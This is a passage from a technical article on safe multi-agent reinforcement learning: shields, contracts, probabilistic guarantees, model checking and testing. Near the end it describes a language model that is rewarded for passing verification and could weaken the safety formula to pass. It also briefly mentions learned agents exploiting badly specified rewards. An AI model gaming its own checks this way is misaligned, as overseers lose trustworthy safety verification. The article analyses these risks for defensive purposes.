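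4. If the starting state is in the region, it certifies the contract and gives each agent its list for every state. Adalat and colleagues call these lists local masks.

All the promises can now depend on one another, because the program checks them together. The proof goes one step at a time. If all agents have kept their promises so far, the team is in the winning region. Every combination of permitted actions keeps it there, so the agents also keep their promises for the next step. The two doorway shields that each relied on the other agent waiting would fail this check, because together they permit both agents to go.

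Each agent must be able to work out its current list from the contract in force and its own observations. The agents then don't have to communicate while they work.

### Two doors and a runner

The Pressure Plate task shows what a promise can add. Three agents share a seven-by-four grid with two doors. Each door is open only while a particular agent, its holder, stands on a pressure plate. The third agent, the runner, has to get through the doors to a goal. The safety requirement is that the runner never becomes trapped, which means that until someone reaches the goal, it must have an open route back whenever it is in a doorway or beyond it.

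Without promises, the runner's shield has to allow for the holder stepping off the plate at any moment. If that happened after the runner had gone through, the door would close behind it and violate the requirement. The shield therefore keeps the runner out of both doorways and everything beyond them, so the runner is safe but can't do its job.

The certified contract contains three promises:

| Agent | Promise |
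|---|---|
| Holder 0 | Does not abandon plate 0 before the goal |
| Holder 1 | Does not abandon plate 1 before the goal |
| Runner | Always has a route back |

When the program computes the masks, it removes stepping off the plate from each holder's list of actions. The doors then stay open behind the runner in every remaining combination of actions, so the runner's list can include going through them.

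This example doesn't really need the new method, because the dependence between the promises runs in only one direction. The runner relies on the holders, and each holder can keep its promise by standing still. A fixed order with the runner last should work too. The search also covered only two candidate contracts, one of which passed.

### Searching for good contracts

Adalat and colleagues tested six tasks, each with two or three learning agents in its standard version:

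| Task | Safety requirement | Candidates | Certified | Do ordinary separate shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep safe gaps | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | Never try to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | Never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Connector (routing) | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Don't block a robot that is delivering a shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
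| Pressure Plate | Always have a route back | 2 | 1 | No |

An ordinary separate shield here must guarantee safety whatever the teammates do. In Connector, an agent can't stop a teammate from driving onto its reserved route, so no shield of its own can keep the route clear. In the warehouse, the robot carrying the shelf and a robot in its way sometimes have to make matching moves in the same step. For Pressure Plate, the comparison team used the cautious rule that keeps the runner away from the doors.

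There was less choice among the certified contracts than their large numbers suggest, because in each task at most two of them made promises stricter than the team's requirement.

The certified contracts are all safe, but some lead to more reward than others, so the program compares them during training. It uses one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the average team return. Once it has tried every contract, it mostly chooses those with the highest recent returns, and in most tasks it also gives some preference to those it hasn't used for a while. It gives recent results more weight because the agents are still learning. The program switches contracts only between episodes, so two agents never follow different contracts at once.

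It selects by return because permitting more actions isn't necessarily better. A strict contract can help a team by settling who does what, as "blue has priority" does at the doorway.

In the three tasks where ordinary separate shields exist, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team with a central controller. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times, for a million steps.

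They also prove that the best return available under the certified contracts equals the best safe return, but only if the library contains a contract that permits the best safe policy. Suppose getting through the doorway is worth 10 for blue and 20 for orange, and the only contract in the library makes orange wait. The team can then never earn more than 10, however long it trains. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the selection procedure will choose the right contract, or that the agents will learn the best policy under it.

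Contracts also bring back the problem of size, because the certification step uses a model of the whole team plus a monitor for every promise. The computation required therefore still grows exponentially with the number of agents. The platoon in these tests had three cars and gaps of less than 20 metres, compared with ten cars and 200 metres for Brorholt and colleagues. The reported training times exclude the time needed to build the library. Ordered promises will usually work better for agents that have a natural order.

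### What no algorithm can do

Some of these restrictions are unavoidable. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied the problem of taking a temporal formula and a network of processors, and finding a program for each processor so that together they satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether such programs exist. This holds even for two processors that each receive their own inputs and can't communicate with each other.

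*Synthesizing Distributed Systems* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) describes a case that algorithms can solve, where the processors form a line and information flows in one direction. But the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of n. Brorholt and colleagues get answers in seconds because they look for much simpler shields, which have no memory and rely on hand-written promises. Their search may therefore fail even when the team could be safe.

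Finding the best policy is also hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, that planning for two agents with different partial views is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even over a limited number of steps. So no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time.

Training a team with penalties faces the same difficulty, because it searches the same enormous space of policies. But the results concern the worst case, and a particular warehouse may be much easier.

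### Agents that see different things

The original splitting method fails when agents observe different facts. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose action 0 or 1. They must choose the same action in one situation and different actions in the other, but only agent 1 can tell which situation they are in.

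If a program splits the central shield one situation at a time, it may require agent 1 always to choose 0. Agent 2 would then need to choose 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, which it can't do because both look the same to it. The split works if agent 2 always chooses 0 and agent 1 adapts to the situation. The 2024 method finds such solutions by considering the choices for all situations together, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists.

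These shields use only the current observation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) adds memory. In its extreme example, two agents that can't see anything must each reach their own target on a small map without colliding. No shield based on current observations can help, because the observations never change. But the agents can count steps, so a person can write a timetable of safe positions, and each agent's shield permits the moves that follow it.

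In general, the designer writes a plan that states which team positions are safe next, with branches and loops where needed. A program turns the plan into one shield per agent. Each shield tracks the situations the team might be in, given what its agent has seen, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

Sometimes there is no such action. Yang and Yoshida call this a shield failure and count it separately from collisions. They tested two plans with agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, the share of runs that ended each way was:

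| Agents | Cells each can see around it | No shield: collided | Cautious plan: all arrived | Permissive plan: all arrived | Permissive plan: shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 72.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

No agents collided under either plan. The cautious plan never failed, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. The permissive plan let them move, but it left them without a safe option in 41% of runs with three agents that could see one cell around them. A real robot would still have to do something, and even standing still may be unsafe if another robot is about to enter its cell. Letting each agent see one cell further reduced the failures to 2%, so for a team like this, better sensors may improve safety more than a better synthesis algorithm.

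The tests counted a collision only when two agents ended up in the same cell, so they missed agents passing through each other to swap places. The simplest specification left the same gap in the corridor.

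## Checking what a safety proof covers

A "provably safe" team of robots is guaranteed never to collide only if certain assumptions about the robots and the building hold. Software can check that this conclusion follows from the assumptions, so mistakes in that step are fairly rare. But people have to examine the actual robots and building to find out whether the assumptions hold. For a shielded team, the formula has to rule out what the owner wants to prevent, and the model has to include every outcome that matters. The sensors also have to report the true state, the other agents have to behave as the proof assumes, and the shield has to check every action.

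### Errors in the formula

Experts get formulas wrong too. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, assess a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and hit an obstacle in at most 10%. Their model uses code 2 for "collided" and code 3 for "reached the goal", but the printed formulas swap the two. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results make sense only if the codes are swapped back, so this is probably a misprint. The printed reward function has a similar slip. It subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a crash. A human reader can guess what was intended in both cases, but a model checker would check the formula as written.

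The vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the formula computes an average, which came out at 17.5. The average would be the same if the vehicle spent 35 steps in the zones on half its missions, breaking the requirement each time, and none on the other half.

In operation, a wrong formula shows up as an accident that the monitor didn't flag, so it is much better to find the error on paper. Before anyone runs the prover, people who know the warehouse can write down a dozen short runs and mark each as acceptable or not, without looking at the formula. For the corridor, the list would include two robots in one cell, two robots that swap places, a robot that runs into another stopped by the wall, and two robots that never move. If the formula classifies a run differently from its mark, either the formula or the mark is wrong. It also helps to synthesise a policy from the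 formula alone, with no reward, and watch how the robots behave.

### A brake that fails one time in a hundred

In the braking example, a robot at distance 4 and speed 3 is inside the winning region, so the proof covers it. It brakes from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0, and stops one cell short of the obstacle. Suppose that each braking attempt fails independently with probability 0.01, and that the robot then keeps its speed for that step. A single failure is enough to make it hit the obstacle, so it survives only if all three attempts succeed:

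P(crash) = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297

The "provably safe" robot crashes about 3% of the time, even though the proof is correct, because the proof's model has no transition for a failed brake.

Adding that transition to the safety game would only keep the robot parked for ever, so a model with probabilities is more useful. For a robot at speed 3 that brakes until it stops, the risks are:

| Distance when braking starts | Chance of a crash | Failures that cause a crash on their own |
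|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.97% | Any of the three |
| 5 | 2.00% | The first or the second |
| 6 | 1.02% | The first |
| 7 | 0.04% | None |

An owner who accepts a risk of 0.1% would have the robot start braking at distance 7. But the 0.04% figure holds only if the brake failures are independent. If the cause is a worn brake pad, the brake may fail on every attempt in the same approach. If that happens in one approach out of a hundred, the risk is 1% whether the robot starts braking at distance 4 or 7.

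Engineers can find the missing transition before it causes a crash by logging every state, command and next state, and checking that the model lists each outcome. One record of a robot continuing at speed 3 after a command to slow to 2 is enough to refute the model, even if the hall was empty. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, engineers need about 300 braking attempts if the failure rate is 1%, and about three million if it is one in a million. Tests with heavy loads, wet floors and low batteries, where braking is more likely to fail, are therefore more useful than the same number of tests in good conditions.

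### Sensors, teammates and the filter

At speed 3 and distance 3, the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle. If its sensor reads 4, the shield looks up the wrong state and treats the robot as safe. A reading one step old is worse, because the robot has moved three cells since. Wrong readings often show up as jumps that the model rules out, or as a shield that suddenly has no safe action left. Engineers can measure the error by comparing the readings with an independent measurement, such as one from an overhead camera, and then subtract the largest error from every distance before the shield uses it.

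For a neural network policy, a verifier can check a range of sensor readings at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier searches for any reading within the sensor's error range that would make the robot drive forward. Such tools are fairly mature, but they check one decision at a time and can't show that a series of individually acceptable decisions is safe.

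Promises between agents can also fail in more ordinary ways. Someone may push a robot off the pressure plate it promised to hold, or an update may reach only half the fleet, so that every robot keeps its promises but the promises are no longer compatible. The monitors that certified a contract can also run while the team works and report which agent broke which promise. Before deployment, a tester can break one promise at a time in the simulator to see whether the result is something that may be tolerable, such as a trapped runner, or something intolerable, such as a ten-car pile-up. To catch partial updates, the robots can compare contract versions when they start and not work together if the versions differ.

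Commands can reach the motors without the shield's approval. A manual override may send them there directly, or the shield may answer too late. If a shield is as slow as the one Corsi and colleagues timed, a designer short of computing time will be tempted to call it less often. A simple check is to compare the number of commands that reach the motors with the number the shield approved, since any difference means that some got past. The tester should also send unsafe commands on purpose, slow the computer down and cut the network. Restarts need a separate test because the proof covers only a team that starts inside the winning region, and a person can move a robot outside it before a restart.

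### Tests that start near the danger

Ordinary tests can miss a weakness that a model checker misses too. Imrie and colleagues had their vehicle drive 500 missions with random positions, checked a model of it in PRISM, and then ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle:

| | Requirement | Random starts | Model checking | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
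| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests and the model check, then failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The model check added little independent evidence, because Imrie and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 simulated runs of the same vehicle. If few of those runs began near the obstacle, the probabilities mostly describe runs that began elsewhere.

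With 500 missions, the margin of error around the 60.8% success rate is about four percentage points, so the vehicle may never have met the 60% requirement. The drop to 57.6% could also be chance. Under the verification procedure, a separate team writes the plan and the developers don't see it, which at least keeps anyone from tuning the vehicle to the test.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

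All this assumes that there is a model to check. A common objection to shields is that designers rarely have one, and that many of them chose reinforcement learning for that very reason. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, answer it by learning the model from data and allowing for the error:

1. They try every action in every state of a simplified model many times, usually in a simulator, and count the outcomes.
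2. They turn the counts into a range for each transition probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence.
3. They compute a shield against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst probabilities within the ranges.

More data on how often a brake fails can make a shield less restrictive, even if the brake is the same. Suppose engineers see 10 failures in 1,000 braking attempts. The 95% range for the failure rate then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the robot at distance 4 and speed 3 crashes 5.4% of the time, so a shield with a limit of 4% has to keep the robot out of that state. If the engineers instead see 100 failures in 10,000 attempts, the top of the range falls to 1.2% and the worst-case risk to 3.6%, so the shield can allow that state.

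The shield also tracks the remaining risk budget. Before each step, the agent divides this budget among the states it might reach, and the worst-case average of the shares must not exceed the budget. This avoids Heck and colleagues' problem of the two aisles because the agent has to commit in advance, for instance by allowing all the risk in the left aisle and none in the right.

Every policy the shield allows is guaranteed, with a confidence the user chooses, to meet the limit during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 95%. That confidence applies to the whole model, so the range for each unknown transition needs a much higher confidence. With 1,000 unknown transitions, it must be 99.995% for each.

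The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, but with few samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. Shields built from the raw estimates, without ranges, often missed the required level when data were scarce. As the samples increased, agents using the robust shields earned nearly as much reward as agents using shields built from the true probabilities. The experiments are weaker evidence of safety than the proof, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes and three training runs, and a policy that fails 10% of the time has a one in five chance of getting through 15 episodes without a failure.

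Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The user must either know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If the user assumes a minimum of one in a thousand but the brake fails once in a million, the learned model can leave out the failure, just as the hand-written one did. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

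The paper doesn't extend the method to several agents and lists stochastic games as future work. A team with a central controller counts mathematically as one agent, so the shield could cover it in principle, but the data needed would grow exponentially with the number of robots. At 20,000 samples per case, the six-cell corridor would need about 6.5 million samples for two robots and 38 billion for five.

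Other work from 2026 has similar limits. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) starts from a list of possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent trains, so the shield is restrictive at first and loosens later. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) handles several agents moving at once under uncertain probabilities, but its algorithm returns an approximate equilibrium or a certificate that none exists, and an equilibrium can include crashes.

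### RECREG and its three modes

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to minimise the probability of a violation. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is below the threshold for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts, and the task policy is trained as if the rejected action had zero value.

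The thresholds for all the steps add up to no more than the total limit. For example, with a limit of 4% and 100 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.04%. Capping the sum avoids the flaw in shields that check each action separately.

The guarantee depends on what the designer knows:

| Mode | What the program uses | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true transition probabilities | From the first episode |
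| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from experience | With high probability, after enough visits to every action in every state |
| Model-free | A direct estimate of the risk, with no explicit model | In the limit of unlimited training |

For a grid with 225 cells, a lookahead of 10 steps and an error of 0.001, the main part of the formula for the required visits is (10/0.001)² × 225, or more than 22 billion for each action in each state. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments must have used far less data. But until the estimates are good, the agent explores without the guarantee, so someone who needs safety during training has to know the probabilities already or get the data elsewhere. The two modes that learn also assume that a lookahead of some fixed length reveals every unacceptable action.

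In the experiments, both modes met the required safety level in almost all the small tasks, and they fell short mainly in larger ones. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among the possible next states:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety, return | ProbShield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
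| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly below the requirement in one task, within the margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to its simpler choice of actions. They also built a version for video games that plans with a learned neural model, and its guarantee holds only if that model is accurate. All of this work is for single agents, and they don't mention teams in their plans for future work.

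### Model checking a finished team

A designer with a model but no shield can still check the team after training. This is easier than synthesis because each policy picks one action per state, so the checker can ignore everything the team would never do. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does this for agents that take turns. The program starts from the initial state, gets an action from the network of the agent whose turn it is, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats. A model checker then computes the probabilities.

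In one test, three agents collected coins on a four-by-four grid. The program found that the agents collide with probability 0.36, using 199 states and 47 seconds. Gross trained the agents only to try out the method, and a collision ended the game but carried no other penalty. The figure therefore doesn't measure what MARL can achieve, but it does give information about safety that an average reward doesn't reveal.

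In a simple betting game, a model of everything the agents could do reached 100 million states with 23 agents and ran out of memory with 24. Gross's program checked 100 agents with 100 states in about five minutes. But it hadn't finished checking a complete Pokémon battle after 24 hours.

The method treats a random policy as if it always took its most likely action, so a robot that goes through the doorway 49% of the time would count as one that always waits. Agents that take turns can't make the doorway mistake, because the one that moves later sees what the other did. Gross also assumes that every agent sees the full state, though he expects extending the method to partial views to be straightforward.

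Verifying each agent separately takes less computation. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when this is enough to guarantee the safety of the team. One answer is to use contracts. Separate checks are enough if the agents' promises together imply the team's requirement and each policy provably keeps its own promise. Without promises, they aren't enough, because going through the doorway is safe for either robot alone but may not be if both go at once.

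### Searching for coordination failures

When no model exists, the agents can only be tested, and random testing spends most of its time on easy cases. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) propose a method, DisQ, for picking hard ones. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same return from the same situation. If one estimates 100 and the other 20, they have probably learned incompatible plans. DisQ compares these estimates at the start of each candidate test and runs the test only if the gap is unusually large.

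They combined DisQ with random tests and with a genetic algorithm, which recombines the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the worst 5% in random testing:

| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, trained separately | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
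| Two agents covering landmarks, trained separately | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents covering landmarks, one shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, trained separately | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

For the speaker and listener, the genetic tests with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. With three agents on a shared network, DisQ made the tests worse. In the zombie game it made no difference, and between 63% and 85% of the failures there had no large gap at any step. DisQ also needs well-trained agents, because a poorly trained agent's expectations are unreliable.

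Low reward is a poor measure of danger. When two separately trained agents covered landmarks, they collided in 47.6% of the episodes counted as failures because of low reward, but also in 21.7% of the others. Since the others were 95% of all episodes, about nine in ten episodes with a collision counted as passes. Gross and colleagues note that a tester can check directly for unsafe events instead, and testing a collision requirement needs such a check. The failure rate among selected tests also does not measure the rate in normal use, which still has to be estimated from random episodes.

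### Proofs about the physical world

The same debate about models is under way for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers give an AI system three components, which shields also use on a far smaller scale: a mathematical model of the system's effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model.

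Andrew Dickson objected the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even with such rules, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. The robot with the faulty brake is a small example of this problem.

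The proposal already allows for part of this, because its guarantee holds only relative to the model. In its defence, engineers also rely on imperfect models to build bridges, and a proof at least reduces a vague worry about everything the system might do to a list of assumptions that people can test. The procedure of Imrie and colleagues uses formal results in this way, as one piece of evidence in a written safety argument alongside targeted tests and a log of failures after deployment.

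Research from 2026 partly supports each side. Robust shielding shows that a guarantee can hold even when the exact probabilities are unknown, which weakens the claim that a useful proof needs a perfect model. But it doesn't help with an outcome that nobody thought of and that never appeared in the data, which is closer to Dickson's point. Marzari and colleagues report that most verification methods still assume known or well-approximated dynamics, and that there are no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps.

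Safety requirements are generally harder to model and test when they involve more of the world. The rule "never two robots in one cell" involves positions, speeds, brakes and a few sensors, all of which engineers can test in a hall. But no one knows how to model the biology and the intentions of strangers involved in "never help anyone make a dangerous pathogen", let alone test such a model.

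## Why reward design remains common, and when each method fits

A designer who can't model how unfamiliar agents will behave has a good reason not to use formal synthesis. Critics complain that MARL researchers don't use synthesis even when they could. Whether this is fair depends on how many researchers never considered a shield and how many considered one and rejected it.

### Who passes over synthesis

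Researchers who specialise in safety know about shields. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) has a section on them, and three of the twelve rows in its summary table describe filters that block or correct actions. But two of those rows cover the same 2021 work by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, and the table includes none of the later methods that give each agent its own shield. AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, published that 2021 paper, a 2024 paper on a formal controller for welding robots, and a 2025 paper on shields by Brorholt and colleagues. Goodall and colleagues taught their tutorial there in May 2026, using the open-source library MASA-Safe-RL to connect the theory to code.

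The standard software is much more one-sided. The popular libraries covered in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, such as OmniSafe and SafePO, mainly offer constrained learning. Several of the multi-agent benchmarks, which report unsafe events as costs, come from the same research group as MACPO. With these tools, a user can run a Lagrangian method almost at once but has to write a model and a formula before trying a shield.

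Researchers who work on shields, in turn, rarely compare them with a well-tuned penalty. Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants, including independent learners, centralised training, Lagrangian methods and several kinds of shield, but none was a team with a tuned fixed penalty. Pranger and Könighofer report only one penalty in their test with a patrolling agent. Relative to the goal reward and the deduction for each step, it was as low as the penalty that Nouwou Mindom and colleagues used.

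In their other test, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling in. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield that limited risk to 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. This is good evidence that the shield works, but it is only weak evidence against penalties because a larger penalty might have kept the agent further from the lava. Brorholt and colleagues tested penalties much more fairly by repeatedly doubling the penalty until safety got worse.

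### Reasons for staying with rewards

Many designers say they have no usable model. A simulator is a model, as formal methods researchers can point out, but it may not be one that a shield can use. It produces one next state at a time, while a shield needs a model that gives every possible next state and is small enough to search. In the grid worlds of Pranger and Könighofer, the generated model matches the environment by construction. For a simulator with continuous physics, someone still has to write an abstraction and show that it covers every possible next state.

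Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for verifying agents while they learn still have major limitations. Some need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, some need fully known and differentiable dynamics, and others don't scale to large problems. These methods therefore work for robots whose safety depends on position and speed, but not for agents among people whose behaviour nobody can bound.

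Team size is also a good reason to use reward design in some cases. Gigaflow trained up to 150 agents on one map with rewards alone, while the shielded teams in experiments by Brorholt, Xiao and their colleagues had about a dozen agents at most. But a longer platoon could reuse the same shields, so the obstacle is the number of agents that can affect one another at once when their interactions don't follow a repeated pattern. Parker, who works on model checking, concedes that progress on checking probabilistic systems piece by piece "remains limited". He describes MARL as more scalable and more widely applicable, and suggests verifying the controllers it produces.

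A requirement like "never two robots in one cell" is easy to write as a formula, but one like "drive considerately" is hard. A designer can formalise the requirements whose violation could injure someone and leave the rest to the reward, which works well for physical machines. Writing a reward by hand doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the designer still has to decide which events count. The cars in Tartu that drove round the stop line exploited such a decision. A shield needs an explicit rule, but a program can learn a reward from people's ratings of example behaviour, even if nobody can define what makes that behaviour good.

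Benchmarks and unfamiliar tools explain why people haven't tried shields, but they are no reason to expect shields to fail. Adalat and colleagues took five of their six tasks from general MARL research and had to specify the labels and safety formulas for their tests. A researcher who only wants a high score on such a task has no reason to specify them.

Tools for building shields are improving quickly for single agents, but comparable tools for teams are mostly still to come. With TempestPy, a user who already has a model can build a shield in a few lines of Python. If no action meets the chosen risk limit, the shield allows the least risky ones, so the user should log how often that happens.

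A cautious filter can also reduce return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* warns that a badly designed shield can make agents too conservative, as happened to the runner in the Pressure Plate task. But the loss isn't inevitable, since a central shield raised the CQ-learners' reward on most of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' maps. Some of the lost return also wasn't worth keeping, such as what the platoon gained by driving dangerously close.

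The same survey proposes using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the policy becomes safe. This recovers some return, but the safety proof no longer holds when the agents are deployed. The contracts and probabilistic shields described earlier are better because they allow more behaviour and keep a guarantee.

### Learning first and checking afterwards

A designer who can't synthesise a whole plan may still be able to check one that a learner has found. *Correctness-Guaranteed Strategy Synthesis and Compression for Multi-Agent Autonomous Systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022; not the group behind MACPO) presents such a method, called MoCReL. The example is a quarry where wheel loaders dig stone and trucks carry it to crushers. Some jobs need two machines at once, most take an uncertain amount of time, and in some versions the machines also have to recharge.

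MoCReL simulates the team many times and uses Q-learning to score each action in each state. A model checker then follows the resulting plan, which takes the highest-scoring action in each state, through every delay and event that the model allows. If the checker finds a case where the team never finishes, MoCReL runs more simulations and learns again. If the plan passes, MoCReL deletes the rows that the checker never used. In one case this cut the plan from almost 78,000 rows to fewer than 50, which a person can read.

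The check also protects against mistakes in the reward. Gu and colleagues describe a robot that must catch a cat and should learn to minimise the time taken minus a bonus for the catch. If the user accidentally asks it to maximise this quantity, the robot learns to waste as much time as possible and never catch the cat. If the reward has no deadline, the robot can also arrive after the cat has left. A model checker rejects both plans if the formula requires a catch before the deadline.

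Of 50 quarry models, 41 ended with a plan that passed the exhaustive check. In one that failed, a team of one loader and three trucks reached its goal in more than 97% of simulated runs after learning from a few hundred samples. The plan still failed the check after 100,000 samples, because some sequence of delays left the team unable to finish. A designer who only ran tests would probably have accepted the plan.

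In the quarry experiments, the checker verified that the team always finishes its work, which is a progress property. The same software can also check plans against a formula that forbids collisions, but the reported experiments do not show how often learned plans would satisfy such a formula.

In *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024) keep a filter but give up the exhaustive check. In their main example, four robots make twelve welds on the underside of a car. Before the robots start, a program simulates every pair of movements by different robots and lists the pairs that would collide. A PRISM model then allows only assignments that avoid these pairs and respect the order of the welds, and Q-learning chooses among those assignments to save time. Daniel Kudenko, a co-author, also helped extend reward shaping to several agents,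 so the two research communities overlap.

In 2,000 simulated cycles, the researchers found no safety violations, even when the robots chose at random among the permitted assignments. The safety therefore came from the filter. Learning made the system modestly faster, cutting the average cycle from 19.04 to 18.80 seconds, and from 29.29 to 28.26 seconds when robots sometimes broke down. On their own, 2,000 cycles without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 0.15% per cycle, and the simulator used the same model as the filter. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real cells.

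| Method | Largest teams | How the result is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for a plan, before MoCReL | 4 agents, 3 tasks, fixed task times | Exhaustively |
| MoCReL | 6 agents, up to 6 tasks | Exhaustively, after learning |
| Welding cells | 10 robots, 40 tasks | By sampling |

The tasks differ, so the sizes are only a rough guide. Both hybrids also save effort by planning only which machine does which job and leaving the exact movements to conventional software. The larger welding cells passed a test, based on 113 sampled runs, that the robots complete a cycle with probability at least 0.98. For ten robots, that took under two minutes. But a cell that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of completing 113 runs without a failure, so a requirement such as "one collision in a million cycles" needs a different kind of evidence.

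### Models and formulas written by language models

If writing the model takes the most work, a language model might do it. Delgrange proposes this in a February 2026 paper on "foundation world models", which are reusable models of an environment that a program can verify. When an agent meets something new, a language model writes a candidate specification and a PRISM program that describes the environment. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any errors, and the language model revises its work. The agent then acts, gathers experience and repeats the process.

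In the paper's example, a robot delivering packages in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. The language model updates the specification and the PRISM program, and the robot uses the result to plan another route. The verifier can also mark parts of the model as unreliable. For instance, the robot may plan to take a shortcut it has rarely visited, which the model wrongly predicts is free of forklifts. The verifier should then withhold its certificate until the robot has better data.

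This would help people who train agents but don't know PRISM's language. However, the paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often a generated model omits a hazard. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as the specification drifts.

A successful check also means less when the same language model wrote both the program and the formula. If the model omits forklifts from both, the verifier won't detect the omission. Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model when verification succeeds, which would make this problem worse if the model can change the formula. A formula that permits everything always passes, so weakening the formula may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

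A sensible precaution is to let the language model revise its description of the building, while only people may change the safety formula. The model could then correct "the north corridor is open" if the corridor turns out to be blocked, without being able to alter "never touch a worker". Engineers can test the description against logs, but only people can judge whether the formula matches what they meant.

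Software can make that judgement easier. Given two candidate safety formulas in LTL, a program can find a short run that one permits and the other forbids. If only one formula forbids swapping places in the corridor, the program would show two robots doing so, and a warehouse manager who can't read LTL could immediately say whether that is acceptable. Language models probably make synthesis easier to try, but someone still has to make these decisions and look for hazards that every candidate misses.

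### Choosing a method

Five questions settle most of the choice, if the designer takes them in this order:

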